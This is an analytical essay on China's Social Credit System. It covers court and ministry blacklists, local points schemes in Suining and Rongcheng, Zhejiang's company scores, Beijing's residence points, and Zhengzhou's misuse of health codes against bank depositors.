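Individuals encounter China's Social Credit System through the blacklists of courts and ministries, records of offences and unpaid debts, and voluntary points schemes in some cities. The government does not give every citizen a score, although many people outside China believe that it does and that a low one shuts a person out of ordinary life. Brussee's *China's social credit score*, an article for the German research institute MERICS, describes a fragmented system that uses little automation and deals mainly with businesses.

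Some Chinese accounts add to the confusion. Beijing Review's *Refined social credit system boosts market environment improvement* reports that Americans who joined the Chinese app RedNote in early 2025 often asked whether China tracks citizens' behaviour and gives them scores that affect which services they can use. The state-run magazine says it does, but the only score it describes in detail is Sesame Credit, which is run by a private company, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Sesame Credit rates users from 350 to 950 on such things as their payments, habits and social networks, and a high score can get someone a hotel room without a deposit.

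### The 2014 plan

Officials began building the Social Credit System in the early 2000s, inspired by consumer credit scores in countries like the United States and Germany. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the system, available in English as China Copyright and Media's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). The plan was a response to food scandals, commercial fraud, tax evasion and academic cheating, and it aimed to make government, business, society and the courts more trustworthy. Authorities would record who broke their rules and share the records, so that someone who cheated in one area could lose benefits in others.

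The national lists that came out of this plan can have wide effects, but each covers a narrow range of conduct. A serious tax evader goes on the tax authority's blacklist and may lose access to government grants, but nobody combines the unpaid tax with the person's traffic fines and volunteering into a single score. The plan did not call for large-scale scoring of individuals. The State Council first mentioned personal scores in late 2016, when it proposed to "explore" a system for managing them. By then, several cities had already tried their own scoring systems.

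### The courts' blacklist

The best-known national blacklist, which the Supreme People's Court launched in 2013, covers people who evade court judgments. The court publishes each person's name and part of their identity card number, and transport authorities and financial institutions help enforce restrictions on those listed (Cao, 2026, *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*).

A debtor should not be put on the courts' list merely for having no money. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, sets out the grounds for listing in its *National Basic List of Disciplinary Measures against Dishonest Acts (2025 Edition)*. Courts can list people who are able to comply with a judgment but refuse, who hide assets or stage sham lawsuits, or who obstruct the court with forged evidence, violence or threats. They can also list people who break the rules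 on reporting their assets, ignore an earlier spending limit, or back out of a settlement without good reason.

Someone on the blacklist cannot fly, take any seat on the fastest class of train, or travel first class on other high-speed trains. They cannot stay in starred hotels, play golf at a club, go on holiday, buy property, or carry out luxury home renovations. Their children cannot attend expensive private schools. They also cannot become civil servants or senior managers of state-owned companies. If the debtor is a company, the spending limits also apply to its legal representative and the people who control it.

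Most of these limits are easy to defend. A court has decided that the debtor owes the money, and a debtor who spends it on golf is spending someone else's money. The rule on private schools affects a child who has done nothing wrong, but it can be defended on the same ground, because the fees could go to the creditor and the child can still attend a public school. The ban on government jobs is harder to justify, since a salary would help the debtor pay.

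Debtors also have some redress. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2017 rules, a court should remove debtors from the list within three working days after they pay in full. Someone who disputes an entry can ask for a review by a higher court, which is part of the same system but did not make the entry.

### Suining and Rongcheng

The local scores covered much more than court judgments. In 2010 Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, gave each resident 1,000 points and sorted residents into classes from A to D. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, describes the scheme in *China's Social Credit System: An Evolving Practice of Control* (2018). Residents lost 50 points for a drunk-driving conviction, 30 to 50 for defaulting on a loan, and 35 for having a child without official permission. Those in class A got preference for jobs, while those in lower classes faced closer checks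 when they applied for things such as welfare or a business licence.

Suining also reportedly deducted points for online comments and for petitioning, which in China means taking a complaint to the authorities, often to those above local officials. Local officials had a strong interest in preventing petitions because their superiors judged them partly on the number of complaints from their area. A resident who complained about a corrupt official might therefore lose points under a scheme run by that official's colleagues. This is bundling in Tirole's sense, since drunk driving, which few people would defend, also lowered the same score.

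Chinese newspapers attacked the scheme. Critics compared the classes to the "good citizen" certificates that Japanese occupiers had issued during the war, and argued that the people should rate the government instead. The county dropped the classes. Public criticism therefore stopped a captured score in a country without free elections, although the target was a county government, which state newspapers can criticise much more safely than the national leadership.

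Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, started a similar scheme a few years later. The journalist Simina Mistreanu visited the city for her Foreign Policy article *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (2018). Residents started with 1,000 points. They lost 5 for a traffic ticket, gained 5 for an award from a city department, and gained 30 for a city-level award, such as one for a heroic act. They could also earn points by volunteering or giving to charity, and lose them for littering or jaywalking.

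The city converted the points into grades, from AAA for 1,050 points or more down to D for fewer than 600. Someone with two city-level awards and two traffic tickets would have had 1,050 points, enough for the top grade. Good deeds could therefore cancel out some offences, as they did for the rude taxi driver who gave blood, but a drunk driver dropped straight to grade C. Residents graded AAA could rent public bicycles without a deposit, paid about $50 less for heating each winter and got better terms on bank loans.

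The criteria broadened as smaller communities adapted the scheme. Mistreanu describes a neighbourhood that added its own penalties for abandoning family members, defaming others online and "illegally spreading religion". Nearly everyone disapproves of abandoning family, but the other two offences depend on what the authorities consider defamation or illegal worship. Once residents were used to the points, a neighbourhood could add political and religious conduct without an order from the national government.

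By 2019 the central government had turned against such schemes, stating that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens and that any penalty had to be based on formal legal documents. Wenzhou, which had announced ambitious plans in 2014, introduced a scheme that offered only rewards. Rongcheng rewrote its rules in 2021, and residents now have to apply to take part and cannot be penalised. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes and notes that few people use them.

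This change removed most of the scores' power to harm people and probably most of their power to change behaviour. People who litter have no reason to join a voluntary scheme that rewards good conduct, and people who already volunteer can collect the discounts without changing their behaviour. This supports Cristie Ford's suspicion that a score with enough exemptions to respect people's rights would achieve little.

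### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council issued *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*, which sets out 23 measures. Cities may still rate individuals, but they may use the ratings only as a reference when deciding whom to reward. The ratings may not include private information or anything unrelated to credit. A penalty that takes away a right or adds a duty must have a basis in a law or regulation, which can be a local one. A government department that breaks its promises to investors or contractors also gets a bad record and can lose access to public funds.

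Some measures are meant to prevent abuse, but others extend the system. The same document called for new blacklists covering property, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts. In July 2026 China.com.cn, a state news site, reported new rules for a blacklist in finance.

A national list limits which penalties can be imposed. GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reports that a new edition replaced the 2025 one in April 2026 and will be valid for two years. The new edition contains 14 types of penalty, as the Commission's first edition (2021) did. Some, such as bans from a profession or from leaving the country, take away rights. Others withdraw advantages, such as government grants and awards, or subject people to closer supervision. The rest are decisions by private bodies, such as a bank's refusal of a loan after reading someone's record.

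The 14 types include blacklisting, and the 2025 edition named about forty blacklists. Most are for firms that break the rules of a particular industry, but several can affect ordinary people, including those who cheat to get welfare payments or public housing. Someone who persistently refuses military service can lose access to government jobs, foreign travel and, for a time, further education.

One blacklist covers serious breaches of a section of the Cybersecurity Law that prohibits pornography and incitement to ethnic hatred, but also harming the "national honour" and using false information to disrupt social order. Costica Dumbrava's principle that a state should penalise only what the law forbids gives little protection here, because the law forbids some political speech. Tirole's warning about fake news also applies to the rule on false information.

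People now have a clearer way to remove records that count against them. The Commission's *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair* (2025), in force since 1 April 2026, divide records into three grades.

| Grade | Typical record | Earliest application to clear it | Longest publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A warning or small fine | Once the person has met their obligations | 3 months, and usually none |
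| Ordinary | A larger fine | 3 months | 1 year |
| Serious | Loss of a licence, or a place on a ministry's blacklist | 1 year | 3 years |

Applicants have to correct what they did wrong and promise publicly that their documents are genuine. They apply free of charge through Credit China, the government's website for these records, and should normally hear back within ten working days. If the application succeeds, the authorities stop publishing, sharing and using the record, and lift the penalties attached to it. Credit China in principle does not publish individuals' records, so the main benefit for individuals is that agencies stop using the record.

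The weak point is that the same agency creates a record, hears objections to it, and decides whether to clear it. Eastmere has an outside panel for objections. A company can challenge a fine in court, but its record normally stays public until the case is over.

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, has removed records of many small overdue debts from a separate database, which lenders use to check borrowers. It says the policy covers overdue amounts of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,420) from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid in full by the end of March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply. The database covers 1.16 billion people, and Yicai Global's *China to Go Ahead With One-Off Personal Credit Reset for Small Defaults* describes the clearance as the first major one since the database opened in 2006. By late April, more than a million borrowers in the Beijing area had benefited,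 according to GMT8 Press' *In the Beijing area, over one million entities have successfully eliminated their* (2026).

The policy deprives lenders of some information, because a small default may predict a larger one. But many of these borrowers got into difficulty during the pandemic, so their defaults are a poor predictor of how they will behave in normal times. The central bank has hidden the entries, not deleted them, so they could be restored later.

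China still has no national law on social credit. The government published a draft for comment on 14 November 2022, and CMS, an international law firm, noted that there had been no news of it since. The draft sets out duties for government, companies, social organisations and the courts, according to China Briefing's *Building China's Social Credit System*. The legislature's plan for the five years to 2028 (translated by NPC Observer, 2023) lists the law in its second tier, which is for bills to be considered once conditions are "ripe".

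NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the law as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. The law is not among the 34 bills that the National People's Congress Standing Committee plans to review in 2026, or among those its plan lists as in preparation. The committee can take up bills outside its plan, but passage in 2026 looks unlikely. Until a law passes, people depend on rules that the Party leadership and the cabinet can rewrite without a legislative vote.

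### Whether lists and scores change behaviour

The number of people on the courts' blacklist fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade, and fell again in 2025. Shao Changmao, a senior enforcement official at the Supreme People's Court, called this a positive signal that the court's measures and the Social Credit System were having an effect.

The figures are weak evidence for that. The list gets shorter when debtors pay, but also when courts add fewer people or when entries expire. The 2025 measures directed courts to apply the listing criteria strictly, which would shorten the list even if no more debtors paid. If a shorter list shows that the blacklist works, its growth over the previous decade, when many of the same penalties already applied, should count as evidence against it. Probably neither trend is strong evidence on its own, because the number of unpaid judgments also depends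 on the economy.

A better test would compare people on the list with similar debtors who were not on it, as Hsieh and colleagues compared signers of different petitions in Venezuela. If some courts had started listing debtors earlier than others, for example, researchers could check whether payment rose first there. They would also have to separate the effect of the list from that of criminal law, since debtors who pay may fear prison more than the loss of air travel. Chinese courts held 4,461 people criminally responsible in 2025 for refusing to comply with judgments.

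Debtors on the list can also evade its restrictions. Cao describes a debtor from Jiangsu province, surnamed Gu, who bought plane and high-speed rail tickets despite the ban and made 25 trips abroad, including to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. His own account was frozen, so he paid with his parents-in-law's bank cards. The courts convicted him, but only after he had spent 300,000 yuan (about $43,000) on travel, massage parlours and gifts to video game streamers. One case cannot show how common evasion is, but a travel ban probably works best on debtors who need to fly for business and have no relatives willing to help them hide money.

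The evidence for the cities' scores is weaker. Comparing the number of volunteers before and after Rongcheng introduced its points would count people who merely started reporting what they already did as new volunteers. It would also miss any decline in good deeds that earn no points, which Hong, Tirole and Zhang's work on moral licensing gives reason to expect. Now that the schemes are voluntary, comparing members with other residents would be misleading, since helpful people have more reason to join.

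Trust is harder still to measure. In a survey described by Good Authority, a political science website, 76 per cent of respondents considered a general lack of trust a problem in Chinese society, and many saw social credit as a way to strike back at con artists and polluting firms. This shows that people want something to increase trust, but not that the system has done so. Gong Jiong, an economist in Beijing, told Beijing Review that better records reduce default and make it easier for small firms with good records to borrow. This is plausible, but it supports keeping financial records much more than awarding points for good citizenship.

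### What surveys of approval show

*China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) reports the best-known survey, conducted online in 2018 with 2,209 people. It found that 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. Support was strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban people, who might have been expected to care most about privacy but also stood to gain most from benefits such as renting a shared car without a deposit.

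It is less clear what these people approved of. More than 80 per cent used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, while about 7 per cent said they belonged to a local government's scheme. Many may have been thinking of easy hotel check-ins when they answered, and may have known little about what a government blacklist does.

Support also depends on what the government does with the information. Researchers at the University of California San Diego surveyed 1,173 urban adults between January and April 2020, according to *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, a summary by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford. Liu reports in *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit* that most respondents favoured many parts of the systems, but not unconditionally. Communist Party members were slightly more opposed to the harshest measures than other people, which Liu suggests may be because the state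 watches them more closely.

In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) tested whether support depends on what people know, using a survey experiment with 750 college students in three regions. They told some students about the system's potential for repression and emphasised to others its role in keeping social order. Learning about repression reduced support by 12 per cent, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. Emphasising social order did not increase support.

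The students had probably heard about social order already. The researchers examined 650 reports on social credit in Chinese state media and found that only about 18 (2.8 per cent) included anything negative. In a nationwide survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned about the system from state media supported it more. The survey cannot show that the media caused this support, since people who trust the government may also choose to read its newspapers. The experiment is better evidence about cause, although students may react differently from older people.

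Support fell once the students in the experiment knew more, which counts against the assumption that Chinese people care less about privacy. Western commentators often make this assumption, as MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) notes. But the experiment does not show that state media created most of the support. If 80 people in 100 approved and the number then fell by 12 per cent, about 70 would still approve.

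The experiment also does not show what people would think if they could read and argue freely. A short passage in a survey has much less influence than years of critical reporting would, though a free press would also publish replies from the system's defenders. Some of Kostka's respondents were probably also guarded in their answers, since few policies anywhere have a disapproval rate of only 1 per cent.

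Even sincere and well-informed approval would only partly settle whether the system is legitimate. Instrumentalists could take it as evidence that the system does some good, but they would still need to know whether debtors pay and whether innocent people suffer. Proceduralists would ask whether citizens chose the criteria and could change them, and answering a survey gives citizens no such power. Most respondents will also never be blacklisted, so their approval is weak evidence of whether the state treats blacklisted people fairly. I think high approval is good evidence that Chinese people want protection from fraud, but it does little to show that the government has the right to run every part of the system.

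### Agencies, local governments and the centre

The Leiden University dissertation *Trust is good, control is better* traces the development of China's social credit system to tensions between central and local government and to competing interests within the bureaucracy. Larry Catá Backer, a legal scholar who published the 2025 measures with a commentary, argues that officials fought over who would control the data, the algorithms and the penalties, and that their competition defeated any ambition to build one comprehensive system.

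A blacklist appeals to a ministry because other agencies help punish those who break its rules. The Supreme People's Court, for example, can have airlines turn debtors away. This helps explain why there were about forty blacklists by 2025, including separate ones for parcel delivery, geological surveys and earthquake safety assessments. Each may have a reasonable purpose, but the ministry that wants a list gains more from it than it gives up, since others do much of the enforcing and the penalties fall on the people listed.

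Local officials have a different motive, because their superiors assess them on how well they build the system. The 2025 measures provide for continued monitoring of cities and for "demonstration zones" that others can copy. In June 2026 the legislature of Chaoyang, a city in Liaoning province, adopted a social credit regulation that requires local governments to set targets for building the system and appraise progress towards them. Because greater honesty is difficult to measure, officials have reason to launch points schemes, which are easy to announce and count, whether or not residents need them.

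The central government has responded by restricting what the authorities below it can do. Since 2021, agencies have not been allowed to impose penalties beyond the national list unless a law or a central policy document permits it. The Commission's catalogue of public credit information (2025) also bars them from adding kinds of information it does not list to credit records. These restrictions have had some effect, since Wenzhou and Rongcheng both dropped their penalties after the central government objected. The definition of social credit has also narrowed. Chaoyang's regulation defines it as meeting one's legal and contractual obligations, which leaves out much of what the early scores covered.

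Both rules have large exceptions. Local legislatures can add penalties for their own areas, and the Party leadership and the State Council can authorise a blacklist through a policy document alone. In the 2025 edition of the penalty list, the authority for the blacklists on welfare and public housing is the government's own 2014 plan, which no legislature passed. The plan is also part of the authority for the blacklist on internet conduct.

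Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) concluded that citizens were no better protected from state control after the 23 measures. That understates the limits that now bind cities, but it is fair about the central government. Brussee points out that the authorities can suppress dissidents covertly without a score, which may be why they gave up personal scoring so readily. A county that deducted points for petitions today would be breaking central rules, but China has no independent court or elected opposition that could stop the central leadership from treating petitioning as dishonest conduct.

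## Company scores in Zhejiang and residence points in China's large cities

Zhejiang, a prosperous coastal province, publishes a social credit score out of 1,000 for businesses. Part of the score depends on honours from government bodies, and firms with current or former officials in senior positions score slightly higher. The city of Beijing also gives points for official awards when it decides which migrants may become permanent residents, so in both systems whoever grants the honours controls part of the score.

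### How Zhejiang scores a firm

By June 2021 Zhejiang had scored 3 million businesses. Its guidelines, which Lin and Milhaupt describe in their study of the scores, divide 1,000 points among five categories. The data come from courts, tax offices and other public bodies, so customers' complaints and a firm's profits do not count.

| Category | Maximum points | What changes the score | Average for listed firms, July 2021 |
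|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 80 | Blacklisted managers or owners, irregular operations | 79.5 |
| Finance and taxation | 195 | Unpaid debts, taxes or social insurance | 189.6 |
| Governance | 90 | Failed product inspections, workplace and environmental accidents | 88.6 |
| Compliance | 450 | Fines, criminal records, places on blacklists | 436.0 |
| Social responsibility | 185 | Places on redlists, government awards, donations, volunteering | 70.8 |

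In the first four categories, a firm starts with full marks and loses points for misconduct. In social responsibility, it starts at zero. A place on a redlist earns up to 60 points, and honours and awards from government bodies earn up to another 60. Donations to state-recognised organisations earn up to 35 points. Volunteering in activities approved by the Communist Party earns up to 30, which count toward the same score as tax payments.

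The province calls a score of 850 or more "excellent", 800 to 849 "good", 750 to 799 "average", 700 to 749 "fair" and anything lower "poor". A firm with a spotless record but no points for social responsibility gets 815, so obeying the law is not enough to be rated "excellent". A firm that loses all 30 points for workplace safety can still get that rating if it earns 65 points for redlists and awards.

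Firms with high scores face fewer inspections, while those rated fair or poor face closer supervision. A good score can also help a firm win government contracts and borrow money, which matters most to small businesses.

### The advantage of connected firms

Lin and Milhaupt collected the 1 July 2021 scores of all 531 Zhejiang companies listed on mainland China's stock exchanges. About three quarters were rated excellent, and only 11 were rated fair or poor. The scores ranged from 541 to 935.

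The researchers then looked for the characteristics that go with a high score, using the 414 firms for which they had data on directors. They counted a firm as politically connected if its chief executive or any director had held a government or Party post at division level or above. Division is the third of six levels in the Chinese bureaucracy, counting from the top, and 54 per cent of the firms had someone who qualified. In simplified form, their equation is

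score = *α* + *β* × Connected + *δ* × Debt + other characteristics

where Connected is 1 for connected firms and 0 for others, and Debt is a firm's debts as a share of its assets. The other characteristics include profitability, state ownership, the share of independent directors, size, age, industry and city. *β* is therefore the gap between connected and unconnected firms that are alike in all these ways, and *δ* (delta) shows how the score changes with debt.

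The estimate of *β* is 10.5 points, with a margin of error running from about 1 to 20 points. A gap probably exists, but its size is very uncertain. The result held when Lin and Milhaupt looked only at directors and not at chief executives. It was less certain when they used the percentage of directors with connections.

Heavily indebted firms scored lower. The estimate of *δ* is −50.8, so a firm with debts worth 60 per cent of its assets scores about 10 points less than a similar firm at 40 per cent. In the regression, 50.8 points is the effect of going from no debt to debts as large as the firm's assets, although the article's text describes it as the effect of a 1 per cent increase in debt.

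Profitability had no detectable link with the score, which is unsurprising because the system does not count profits. Board independence had no detectable link either, although firms with more independent directors did better in the compliance category. This is a weak test of whether better-managed firms score higher, because about half of the firms had only the minimum share of independent directors, one third, that China's securities regulator requires.

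The study also does not show that personal connections matter more than state ownership. State-owned firms scored about 11 points higher than private ones, a gap similar to the one for connections. But state-owned firms made up only 15 per cent of the sample, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of zero.

A gap of 10.5 points is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. That many extra points could move a firm from 845 into the top band, but most listed firms were already there, and very few scored near 750, the level below which supervision becomes closer. Political connections therefore probably changed the treatment of only a few of these firms in 2021.

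### Awards, good behaviour or lenient inspectors

Lin and Milhaupt attribute the gap to the social responsibility category, but their figures support this less firmly than their summary suggests. Social responsibility accounts for 4.5 of the 10.5 points, compliance for 4.7 and the other three categories for 1.3. Neither of the two larger figures is statistically significant on its own at the usual threshold, which accepts a 5 per cent risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. Only the social responsibility figure is significant at a looser threshold of 10 per cent, which is a poor reason to credit that category and dismiss compliance.

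Donations can explain little of connected firms' advantage in the social responsibility category. The average listed firm earned 58 per cent of the points available for redlists and awards, but only about 1 per cent of those for charity, or 0.8 of a point. Even if connected firms had earned all the charity points awarded, they would have been only about 1.5 points ahead. Most of their advantage must therefore come from redlists and awards. Donations could become more important later, because firms have so many charity points left to gain.

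Connected firms may deserve their awards. A well-run firm might both attract former officials to its board and win awards. The data on directors end in March 2018, so the 2021 scores cannot have attracted them, but a firm's long-standing reputation could have. Lin and Milhaupt accounted for size and profits, which reflect only part of a firm's reputation.

The compliance points raise a similar problem. Former officials may know the rules well enough to keep their firms out of trouble, or inspectors may go easy on a firm whose director used to be their superior. Zhejiang's records count penalties instead of offences, so a firm that breaks no rules and one that escapes punishment get the same score.

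Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by looking at events that local officials find hard to hide, such as bankruptcies or frauds that a national regulator uncovers. If connected firms really behave better, they should have fewer of these than unconnected firms with similar finances. Lin and Milhaupt leave open whether the scores predict bankruptcies and scandals. If they do not, a high score would give suppliers and lenders little reason to trust a firm.

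### Capture in the open

Zhejiang publishes the weights in its company score, which counts against the suspicion that officials secretly alter the totals to help their friends. A defender could add that governments everywhere honour firms whose conduct they approve of, and conclude that nobody has captured the score. But capture can also happen openly, so publishing the weights does not settle whether they serve the public.

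The items in a company's score serve different interests. An award for cutting pollution can benefit everyone. Volunteering earns points only in activities that the Party approves, so a firm whose staff do equally useful work elsewhere gets no points for it. That rule favours the Party whichever firms earn the points. Lin and Milhaupt note that the Party is also the only social, political or economic actor that the social credit system does not evaluate.

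The scoring rules are thus better evidence of capture than the regressions. The regressions test the narrower claim that connected firms get more points than equally deserving rivals, and the evidence for it is only suggestive.

National agencies set the criteria for redlists, but their local branches decide which of the firms registered in their area go on them. Lin and Milhaupt warn that local officials might raise the scores of local companies to advance their own careers. This would benefit connected and unconnected firms alike, so comparing firms in the same city would not detect it.

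The study covers 531 listed companies out of 3 million scored businesses, in a province with an unusually strong private sector. A small workshop probably depends more on its score than a listed company does and is less likely to have a former official on its board, so connections might matter more or less for small workshops. Because the study uses scores from a single day, it cannot show whether firms began to seek awards or appoint former officials because of the score.

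Other provinces may produce different results because they score firms differently. Draft rules from Hebei, the province around Beijing, would also count information that firms submit about themselves. Under the draft, the rating is a guide for inspectors and not a government endorsement. But Zhejiang is not unusual in using honours, since the National Development and Reform Commission's 2022 catalogue lists honours for honesty among the 12 kinds of information that public bodies may include in credit records.

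### Points for permanent residence

Beijing uses points to award a much scarcer benefit, official residence in the city. Chinese citizens receive official residence, known as *hukou*, where they were born, and may live elsewhere without changing it. Local *hukou* brings better access to schools and public services, and in some of the largest cities the right to buy a home, as Caixin Global's *Chart of the Day* (2019) explains. Beijing introduced its points system for migrants in 2017. In 2019 the city accepted 6,007 people, about 5 per cent of those who applied. The news site TMTPost reported that 6,003 people qualified in July 2026, and that the lowest successful score was 119.92.

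Beijing's draft rules from 2020 required applicants to have paid into the city's social insurance for seven years and to have no criminal record. They awarded points under nine headings, including work, housing, education, tax, age and honours. Each year of insured work was worth 3 points, and each year in a home the applicant owned was worth 1. A doctorate could earn 37 points under the original rules, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing spells out strict residency rules for migrants to the capital*.

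Beijing's 2024 table of points for awards gives 12 points, as many as four years of work would earn, to each of the first 15 contributors named for the highest class of the national prize for scientific and technological progress. The next 15 get 11 points each, and those in places 31 to 50 get 10. A research team could therefore add a colleague to the end of its list with little loss to itself, and save that colleague more than three years of waiting.

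Most of the criteria are easier to defend than a general score for good citizenship. The city has fewer places than applicants, and length of work is a reasonable way to choose. But the criteria also serve the city's plans. Beijing sets the pass mark according to its population target, and the original rules gave extra points to people who moved from the centre to the suburbs. Dong and Goodburn (2019), in *Residence permits and points systems*, conclude that the systems in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen do more to control population than to reduce inequality. Existing residents gain when the city keeps others out, much as Stigler expected established firms to gain from limits on new competitors. Migrants have little influence over the criteria.

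### What applicants try to buy

The points are so valuable that some people offer to sell them. Intermediaries have reportedly arranged for public bodies to give awards to applicants who paid a fee. But the best-documented cases involve certificates and quotas, so the size of the trade in awards is hard to judge.

Shanghai migrants needed 120 points for full benefits under the city's residence permit, and a bachelor's degree or an advanced skills certificate brought 90. An agent named Liu told the Shanghai Daily, for *Illegal trade in diplomas for non-locals*, that a degree cost about 50,000 yuan. A skills certificate cost about 150,000 because someone had to sit the exam in the client's place. A sham marriage to a local, another route to the same total, cost 120,000. Liu claimed to have got more than 20 people to 120 points with bought certificates, but had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

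Two officials in a Shenzhen district personnel department took more than 3.5 million yuan for passing residence quotas to an illegal agency, according to The Nanfang's *Shenzhen Officials Made RMB 3.5M by Selling Hukou Quota* (2014). They controlled a step after the scoring, so they did not need to forge anyone's points.

Scoring did not cause all of this. *Money, fraud and hukou* (He, 2011) reported that sellers in Beijing were advertising residence for 150,000 to 300,000 yuan six years before the city had a points system. Sixth Tone's *Officer Sentenced to 10 Years for 'Hukou' Profiteering* describes a Beijing policeman who took more than 2.6 million yuan between 2002 and 2015 from 19 people who did not qualify, an average of nearly 140,000 yuan each. The shortage of places created the demand for bribes, and the points system gave applicants more things to buy from people outside the residence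 office, such as degrees and certificates.

Beijing has responded with checks and penalties. Under draft operating rules from 2020, the city was to compare the main items in each application with other departments' databases, which makes forged papers less useful. The city's handbook for applicants from the same year bars anyone who submits false documents for that year and the next five, cancels any residence they have already obtained, and shuts out employers who help them. Serious breaches go on the public credit record, so a dishonest application for one score can damage another. The service is free, and under the handbook it is illegal to charge for it. Before granting residence, the city publishes the names of those who qualified so that others can object.

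Many recent cases involve sellers who took clients' money and delivered nothing. China National Radio reported in September 2026 that Shenzhen police had arrested 51 people from an agency that sold professional titles as a route to residence. The agency had taken more than 10 million yuan, and police found no client who had succeeded since 2023. In Beijing, 18 families lost 8.9 million yuan to a man who showed them forged transfer papers, according to the Procuratorate Daily. One couple sold their home in Anhui province to pay him, and their daughter missed her chance to start school in Beijing. In December 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced another swindler to eight years in prison for selling 22 people places in an invented company quota, according to the news site Qianlong.

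The checks may have made it difficult to obtain residence with a bought certificate, but these cases are weak evidence of that. Customers who receive nothing go to the police, while those who obtain residence have every reason to keep quiet, so the number of known swindles is a poor guide to how many purchases succeed.

Firms fall for similar offers. The legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao reported in 2021 that a cleaning company in Huayin, in north-western China, found itself entered in an online contest for the city's best cleaners. Its manager spent 30,000 yuan on votes, but the company missed the top ten, which included two firms with no office or staff. Police estimated that the organisers took about 580 million yuan from firms across China. The contest had no connection with the government, so winning it should not have earned points in a score like Zhejiang's, but the case shows how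 much firms will pay for an honour that brings them only prestige.

### When one body's honours become another's points

An honour becomes more valuable once another public body counts it towards a score. Suppose Eastmere's library committee gives a medal each year to a helpful resident, and the council then makes the medal worth 20 points. Someone with 100 points can now get a half-price bus pass by pleasing the committee. The committee never asked for this power, and it may have no rules on gifts or conflicts of interest because the medal used to bring only recognition. Its members can now raise their friends' scores without access to the scoring program.

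Database checks expose forged medals but not favouritism, because a medal that a committee gave to a member's cousin is still genuine. To find the favouritism, an auditor would have to examine the committee's choice, which is usually a matter of judgement. The same difficulty applies to Zhejiang's awards and Beijing's prizes. In Beijing, the bodies that check points include the city Party committee's propaganda department and the trade union federation, neither of which is independent of the Party.

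Beijing's limit on places gives it one safeguard that Zhejiang lacks. The city accepts about 6,000 people a year, so an undeserved award can deprive another applicant of a place, and that applicant has a reason to object to a suspicious name on the published list. Zhejiang can rate any number of firms excellent, so an undeserved rating there takes nothing obvious from other firms, and they have less reason to complain.

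Governments could limit the damage by counting only honours that have published criteria and judges independent of the body the score serves. This might work for a science prize that outside experts award, but it would work less well for honours that reward loyalty or service to the authorities, since the authorities are best placed to judge those.

Zhejiang could instead remove redlists and awards from the total. Many of them presumably reward conduct that the score already covers, such as paying taxes on time, so the province would lose little information. It would also have to lower the threshold for "excellent", because firms could no longer reach 850 without charity points. With a threshold of 800, for instance, a firm could reach the top band by obeying the law, whatever its relations with the officials who give out awards.

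## Health codes used against bank depositors in Zhengzhou

In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, broke the rules of the Covid-19 health code system by turning the codes of 1,317 bank customers red. The red codes marked the customers as an infection risk and stopped many of them from travelling to demand their frozen savings. The bodies that give out honours in Zhejiang and Beijing, by contrast, can influence a score without breaking its rules.

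### What the colours meant

A health code was a square barcode on a person's phone, coloured green, yellow or red. Hangzhou and Shenzhen had working codes by mid-February 2020, according to Zhao's *China's Health Code* (2022). With some local variation, green let people move around, yellow meant seven days of quarantine at home, and red meant fourteen. *COVID-19 and Health Code* reports that the codes eventually covered at least 900 million users in more than 300 cities.

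Users entered their name, identity number, symptoms and recent travel. The system added test results, lists of known cases and their contacts, and location data from phones. People later had to scan a code at the entrance to each public place, which recorded the visit and displayed their colour. Each city or province ran its own system, so local officials controlled the colours.

The code mostly rated infection risk, which makes it a borderline case of social scoring, but conduct could also affect a person's color. In September 2022, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors* (2022) listed people who had missed the city's mass testing among those who would get a yellow code.

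Henan's rules of August 2021 listed eight groups of people who needed special control and gave everyone else a green code. A confirmed patient had a red code in hospital and for 14 days of isolation afterwards, then a yellow code for 14 days at home, and returned to green if the tests were negative. Zhengzhou Daily (2021) also reported that residents who wanted a wrong colour corrected had to give community staff a negative test, proof of identity, a travel record and a signed pledge. An administrator could then change the code to green by hand.

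People had good reasons to accept the codes, which replaced paper declarations and printed permits and let those who had not been exposed go back to work. *Digital risk distribution and COVID-19* notes that people found it reassuring that only those with green codes would dare to go out, although they did not know exactly how the system assigned the colours. *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics* (Shen and Wang, 2023) cites a survey of users in Wuhan and Hangzhou in which almost four in ten supported extensive use of the codes and very few wanted to restrict or abolish them.

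### How the depositors' codes turned red

On 18 April 2022, four rural banks in Henan shut their online services, supposedly for a system upgrade, and then refused withdrawals at their counters. Investigators found that a shareholder in all four banks had colluded with bank employees to attract deposits illegally through online platforms. Many customers therefore lived in other provinces. The frozen deposits came to more than 39 billion yuan (about $5.8 billion).

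Depositors protested outside the provincial office of the banking regulator on 23 May, and some planned to meet in Zhengzhou again on 13 June. According to accounts collected by China Digital Times, Wang Jin, a 35-year-old depositor from Hebei province, had a green health code half an hour before he reached Zhengzhou on 12 June. It turned red when he scanned the code to leave the railway station, and he was at a police station until the next day.

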